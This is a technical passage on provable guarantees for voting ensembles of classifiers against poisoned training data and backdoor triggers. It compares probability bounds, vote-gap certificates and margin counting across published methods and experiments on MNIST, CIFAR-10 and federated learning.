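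A correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies the variance by 1 + 15ρ. A correlation of 0.1 raises the variance to 3.6 and Cantelli's limit to 15.7%. When the correlation is above about 0.26, Markov's inequality gives a smaller limit than Cantelli's, and it doesn't use the correlation, so measuring the correlation no longer helps. The language-model judges that Kohli tested had an average correlation of 0.39.

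The table shows how much the guarantee improves under each premise when the ensemble is ten times larger. The row for groups of four uses the same method as Cantelli's inequality, but with the fourth power of the deviation from the mean.

| Premise about the clean members' errors | 20 members, 4 poisoned | 200 members, 40 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of at most 10%, any dependence | 26.7% | 26.7% |
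| Correlation of 0.1 between every pair | 15.7% | 11.2% |
| No correlation between pairs | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Independence within every group of four | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| Full independence, SafeNet's formula | 7.8% | about one in 100 billion |

If pairs of members are uncorrelated, doubling the ensemble only about halves the upper limit on the probability of a wrong vote, whereas under full independence doubling squares that limit. With a fifth of the members poisoned, a 99% guarantee requires about 150 members by Cantelli's inequality, compared with 40 by SafeNet's formula. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, Cantelli's limit never drops below 10.6%, so no number of members is enough for a 99% guarantee.

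Checking larger groups quickly becomes impractical. Sixteen members form 1,820 groups of four, and if errors were independent, all four members of a given group would be wrong together on only one input in 10,000. Checking that rate would require a test set of hundreds of thousands of inputs.

### Members trained on separate samples

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves an accuracy guarantee for ensembles whose training data is poisoned. The attacker knows which input the ensemble will classify and can replace a limited number of training examples to make it fail on that input. The attacker can choose different examples for each input.

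Their symbols differ from SafeNet's:

- t is the number of sub-models, which are the members of the ensemble.
- b is the number of training examples the attacker can replace.
- ε' is the highest error rate that a well-trained sub-model can have.
- δ' is the chance that training on a clean sample produces a sub-model with an error rate above ε'. It has nothing to do with the safety margin in SafeNet's formula.

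The theorem says that, with high probability over the choice of training data, the ensemble's error rate under attack is at most

3(2δ' + b/t + ε').

Suppose there are a million training examples and the attacker can replace 100 of them. The method splits the data into 10,000 parts of 100 examples each and trains one sub-model on each part. Suppose also that a sub-model trained on 100 clean examples has at least a 98% chance of erring on no more than 1% of inputs. Then ε' = 1%, δ' = 2% and b/t = 1%, so the ensemble errs on at most 3 × (4% + 1% + 1%) = 18% of inputs.

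The proof first shows that few sub-models are badly trained. The expected share is at most about 2%. The parts are separate random samples, so whether one sub-model is badly trained is independent of whether the others are. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that more than 4% are badly trained to exp(−2tδ'²), or about one in 3,000.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. For an input and a sub-model picked at random, the sub-model may be badly trained (at most 4%), corrupted by the attacker for this input (at most 1%), or well trained and still wrong (at most 1%). Its answer is therefore wrong at most 6% of the time. Inputs on which at least a third of the sub-models are wrong can make up at most 18% of all inputs, because a larger share would push this error rate above 6%. On the other 82% or more, over two thirds of the sub-models are right, so the majority is right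 too.

The counting argument is Markov's inequality again, applied to the share of wrong votes. It works even if all the well-trained sub-models err on exactly the same inputs. Only the training samples need to be independent, which owners can arrange by splitting randomly drawn data, though they can't ensure that the resulting models make different mistakes.

If the proof only had to guarantee a correct majority, it could use a cut-off of a half instead of a third, which would lower the error limit from 18% to 12%. The stricter cut-off of a third gives the winner more than a bare majority, and Gao and colleagues use the extra votes to certify individual predictions.

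The attacker might also reorder the examples, which would change the contents of any parts assigned by order. The full proof therefore uses a hash function to assign examples to parts, as Levine and Feizi do, and trains sub-models only on parts with enough examples. The proof also assumes that some rule the method could learn classifies every clean input correctly, which is unlikely for data with ambiguous or mislabeled images.

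The constants make the theorem a poor planning tool. To guarantee an error rate of 12%, the proof requires sub-models that reach a 1% error rate at least 99% of the time. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that the guaranteed accuracy approaches 100% as the dataset grows, if the number of bad examples grows more slowly than the dataset.

That condition on the attacker is necessary in general. Gao and colleagues describe a task in which the inputs lie on two parallel circles, one for each class, and a plane between them separates the classes perfectly. To change the answer at one point, an attacker flips the labels in a short arc around it and in the opposite arc on the other circle. A tilted plane then fits the altered labels perfectly, so the learner cannot tell from the training data that the original plane was right. An attacker who can flip any fixed share of the labels, however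 small, can push the error rate of any ordinary learning method close to 100%, because the attack can target each input in turn.

SafeNet can tolerate a fixed share of poisoned owners because the attacker can't tamper with the other owners' data. When an attacker can place bad examples anywhere, the ensemble needs more than two members per bad example. If 1% of all examples are bad, each member trains on fewer than 50 examples on average, no matter how large the dataset is.

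The same paper has a simpler defence without voting, which is to train a single model on a small random sample of the data. In the case with a million training examples, a random sample of 100 contains none of the 100 bad examples at least 99% of the time. This defence works only if the attacker can't predict the sample, and it gives no certificate for individual predictions.

### Certificates for single predictions

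The vote-gap certificate, which needs no error rate, covers any number of changed votes below half the gap. Theorem 3 of the SafeNet paper writes the largest such number as

⌈gap/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose 20 digit readers cast 11 votes for 7, five for 1 and four for 9. The gap is six, so the certificate covers two changed votes. An attacker does most damage by moving votes from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two each time. Two moves leave 7 ahead by nine votes to seven, and a third produces a tie.

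Levine and Feizi prove a slightly sharper version for ensembles that break ties in favour of the lower class number. A tie between class 7 and class 1 goes to class 1, so the certificate in this example still covers only two changes. If class 1 had 11 votes and class 7 had five, it would cover three, because class 1 would win the tie. Their certificates count added or removed training examples instead of owners.

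The certificate still holds when an operator sees only the votes of an ensemble that is already poisoned. If the observed gap is ten votes and the attacker controls at most four, correcting those four votes could not change the winner, so the answer is the one an unpoisoned ensemble would have given.

SafeNet can add random noise to the vote counts to protect the owners' privacy. The operator then sees only an approximate gap, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the certificate becomes probabilistic.

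### Turning certificates into an accuracy guarantee

A certificate doesn't show that an answer is right, but test data with known answers can show how often the ensemble is both right and hard to overturn. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a guarantee for a different attack, in which an adversary changes some of the measurements in each input, as a faulty sensor might. Each member uses only some of the measurements, so the adversary can corrupt only a limited number of members. The same arithmetic applies to members with poisoned training data.

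The method needs test inputs that nobody used to train or choose the members. For each input, the operator calculates the margin, which is the number of votes for the correct class minus the largest number for any other class. The margin is negative if the ensemble is wrong. Changing one vote lowers the margin by at most two, so t changed votes can cause a failure only if the margin is 2t or less. The share of test inputs with a margin of 2t or less estimates the worst-case failure rate.

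A sampling term allows for luck in the choice of test inputs. With M test inputs and a confidence level of 1 − α, it is

√(ln(1/α)/(2M)).

At 99% confidence, this is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 inputs and 4.8 points for 1,000.

If the ensemble of 20 has a margin of eight or less on 400 of 10,000 test inputs, its failure rate with four poisoned members is at most 4% + 1.5% = 5.5%, with 99% confidence. Mesterharm and colleagues recommend computing the exact binomial limit instead, which here gives about 4.5%.

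This guarantee holds even when the members' errors are dependent, because the operator counts how many members are wrong together on each input. For the clean members that err on 2% of easy inputs and 82% of hard ones, nearly every hard input would have a low margin, so a count of margins would give about 10%, which is the true failure rate.

The method is somewhat pessimistic. The operator doesn't know which members are poisoned, so the count allows for four extra wrong votes even when some of the members already in error are the poisoned ones. For example, suppose there are two classes and all 20 members behave during testing like independent clean ones, each with a 10% error rate. The margin is then eight or less on 1.1% of inputs, while the exact failure rate is 0.33%.

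Mesterharm and colleagues give an example of an ensemble whose 25 members detect italic characters. The members' errors were visibly dependent. The ensemble was wrong on about 6% of 5,248 test inputs, and an adversary who corrupted five members could raise that error rate to 10% at most.

Several premises remain:

- The attacker must control no more than t votes. Test data can't confirm this, because poisoned members may behave well during the test.
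- New inputs must come from the same population as the test inputs. A hospital that buys new scanners has to repeat the count.
- The trigger must not change the clean members' votes. If it misleads some of them, more than t votes can change.
- The test data must be representative and have correct labels. If four of 20 owners are poisoned and each supplies a twentieth of the test inputs, they could submit only easy ones. A measured share of 4% could then hide a true share of 5%.

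Owners who compare several ensembles on the same test data also need a larger sampling term, because the best result may be partly luck. For ten candidates and 10,000 inputs, dividing the 1% chance of error among the candidates raises the term from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Bax makes the same kind of correction when using one dataset to choose the number of voters.

### Certified accuracy in experiments

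Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that an ensemble classifies correctly by a margin too large for t changed votes to overturn. On CIFAR-10, with ten owners, SafeNet's accuracy was 62.8% without an attack. Chaudhari and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 51.9% for one poisoned owner and 39.8% for two. About 11% of photos were therefore classified correctly by only one or two votes, and another 12% by three or four.

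SafeNet's accuracy theorem gives no guarantee here if even one owner is poisoned, but counting votes still gives a useful one. If the test used 10,000 photos, subtracting the sampling term from 39.8% leaves a guaranteed accuracy of about 38% on new photos with two poisoned owners.

Levine and Feizi tested ensembles whose members train on disjoint parts of one dataset. The last column below gives the number of added or removed training images at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

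| Data | Members | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Changed images at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
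| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

More members allow larger vote gaps, but each member has less training data. For MNIST, the gain from 3,000 members outweighs the loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, splitting the data more finely reduces both accuracy and certified robustness.

On MNIST, the certificates give guarantees for an ensemble where the accuracy theorem gives none. With 3,000 members, the average member is wrong slightly more than half the time, so the theorem guarantees nothing even without an attack. Yet the ensemble classifies half of the test images correctly with a vote gap large enough to survive 509 changes. The members' errors are also correlated. If 1,200 members were each right 77% of the time independently, their vote would almost never be wrong, but the actual vote was wrong on about 4% of images.

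Certificates are much larger when the attacker can change only labels, because every member can then learn from all the unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 such members had 50% certified accuracy against 392 flipped labels and 89% accuracy without an attack.

For bagging, Jia and colleagues certify the ensemble of models trained on all possible random draws, and estimate its vote shares from the models they train. If the attacker modifies existing examples, the gap between the top two classes' vote shares must exceed twice the fraction of draws that contain a bad example for the guarantee to hold. In the earlier MNIST example with 100 bad images, 15.4% of draws contain a bad image, so the top class must lead by about 31 percentage points.

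With 1,000 members, certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% against 100 poisoned images. The certificates rely on estimated vote shares, so they hold with a chosen level of confidence. No method can certify more from the same vote shares unless it assumes something about how the members learn.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses the same idea to certify the pooled design that Chaudhari and colleagues compared with SafeNet. The setting is federated learning, in which many devices or organisations (clients) train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. With 1,000 clients and 500 models, each trained by ten randomly chosen clients, certified accuracy on MNIST was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61.

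Sampling causes that sudden end. With 61 malicious clients, about 47% of all possible groups include at least one, so a near-unanimous vote across all groups could still be certified. But with only 500 models, the vote gap that can be proved at the required confidence would fall just short of the gap needed, even if all 500 agreed.

Cao and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment with sensor data from 30 smartphone users. They could train a model for each of the 435 pairs of users, so their certificates were exact. Certified accuracy fell to zero at nine malicious users, when 225 of the 435 pairs included at least one of them.

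When votes scatter over many classes, the run-off voting described earlier can enlarge the certificates.

None of these certificates covers changes to the input itself, such as a trigger that also misleads clean members. Rose and Oprea (2026) cover such changes in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. Their attacker can alter a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount, and can make a limited change to the input. The method trains each member on a random sample of the data with random noise added, and also adds noise to the input.

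An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it limits how far an attack can shift the distribution of noisy training sets and inputs, and therefore how far it can shift the vote shares. The method then checks whether any shift within that limit could put another class ahead.

Noise helps because it partly hides small changes. If a member's sample contains one altered image and the input is untouched, plain bagging treats that member's vote as lost. With the noise level that Rose and Oprea used for MNIST, a change of size 1 to the training image can shift the vote's probabilities by at most 68 percentage points. (If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1.) For a change of size 2, the limit is 95 points, so the noise offers little protection. In their experiments, the advantage over plain bagging had nearly disappeared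 at that size.

On images of the digits 1 and 7, the method kept over 45% certified accuracy when the attacker altered 2% of the training images and also the input, each by at most size 1, without changing labels. An earlier method that adds noise but doesn't subsample gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the training images were altered. A 45% guarantee of overall accuracy is weak for a task with two classes, since random guessing would be right half the time under any attack. The certificates are more useful for identifying individual predictions that the attack can't change. Producing them also takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 models used in the MNIST experiments.

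### Before and after training

Before training, there are no votes to count, so designers must rely on formulas. Markov's inequality gives a target for p that is safe under any dependence between errors. To guarantee 90% accuracy with 20 members, four of them poisoned, p must be at most 3.75%. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 20% would be low enough. Designers could train a pilot ensemble on similar data and measure its vote margins to find out where a real ensemble falls between these figures.

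After training, counting margins on test data gives a better guarantee than any of the formulas, because the count reflects any dependence among the members. The guarantee applies only to the ensemble that the owners tested. If one hospital retrains its model, the margins may change and the owners have to count again.

Once the ensemble is in use, the operator can also check the gap on each new input. Suppose a doctor reviews every scan on which the ensemble of 20 has a gap of eight or less. Four poisoned members can't reverse an answer with a larger gap, so an unreviewed answer can be wrong only if the ensemble would have been wrong without the attack.

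In the example with 10,000 test inputs, suppose the ensemble was wrong on 150 of the 400 with low margins. Without reviews, the guarantee allowed failures on up to 5.5% of inputs. With reviews, wrong answers that no doctor sees make up at most 1.5% + 1.5% = 3% of inputs.

The attacker can still make doctors review more scans. Changing four votes can reduce a gap of 16 to eight. With two classes, the attacker can therefore force a review of any scan that at least two of the 20 members would otherwise have misclassified.
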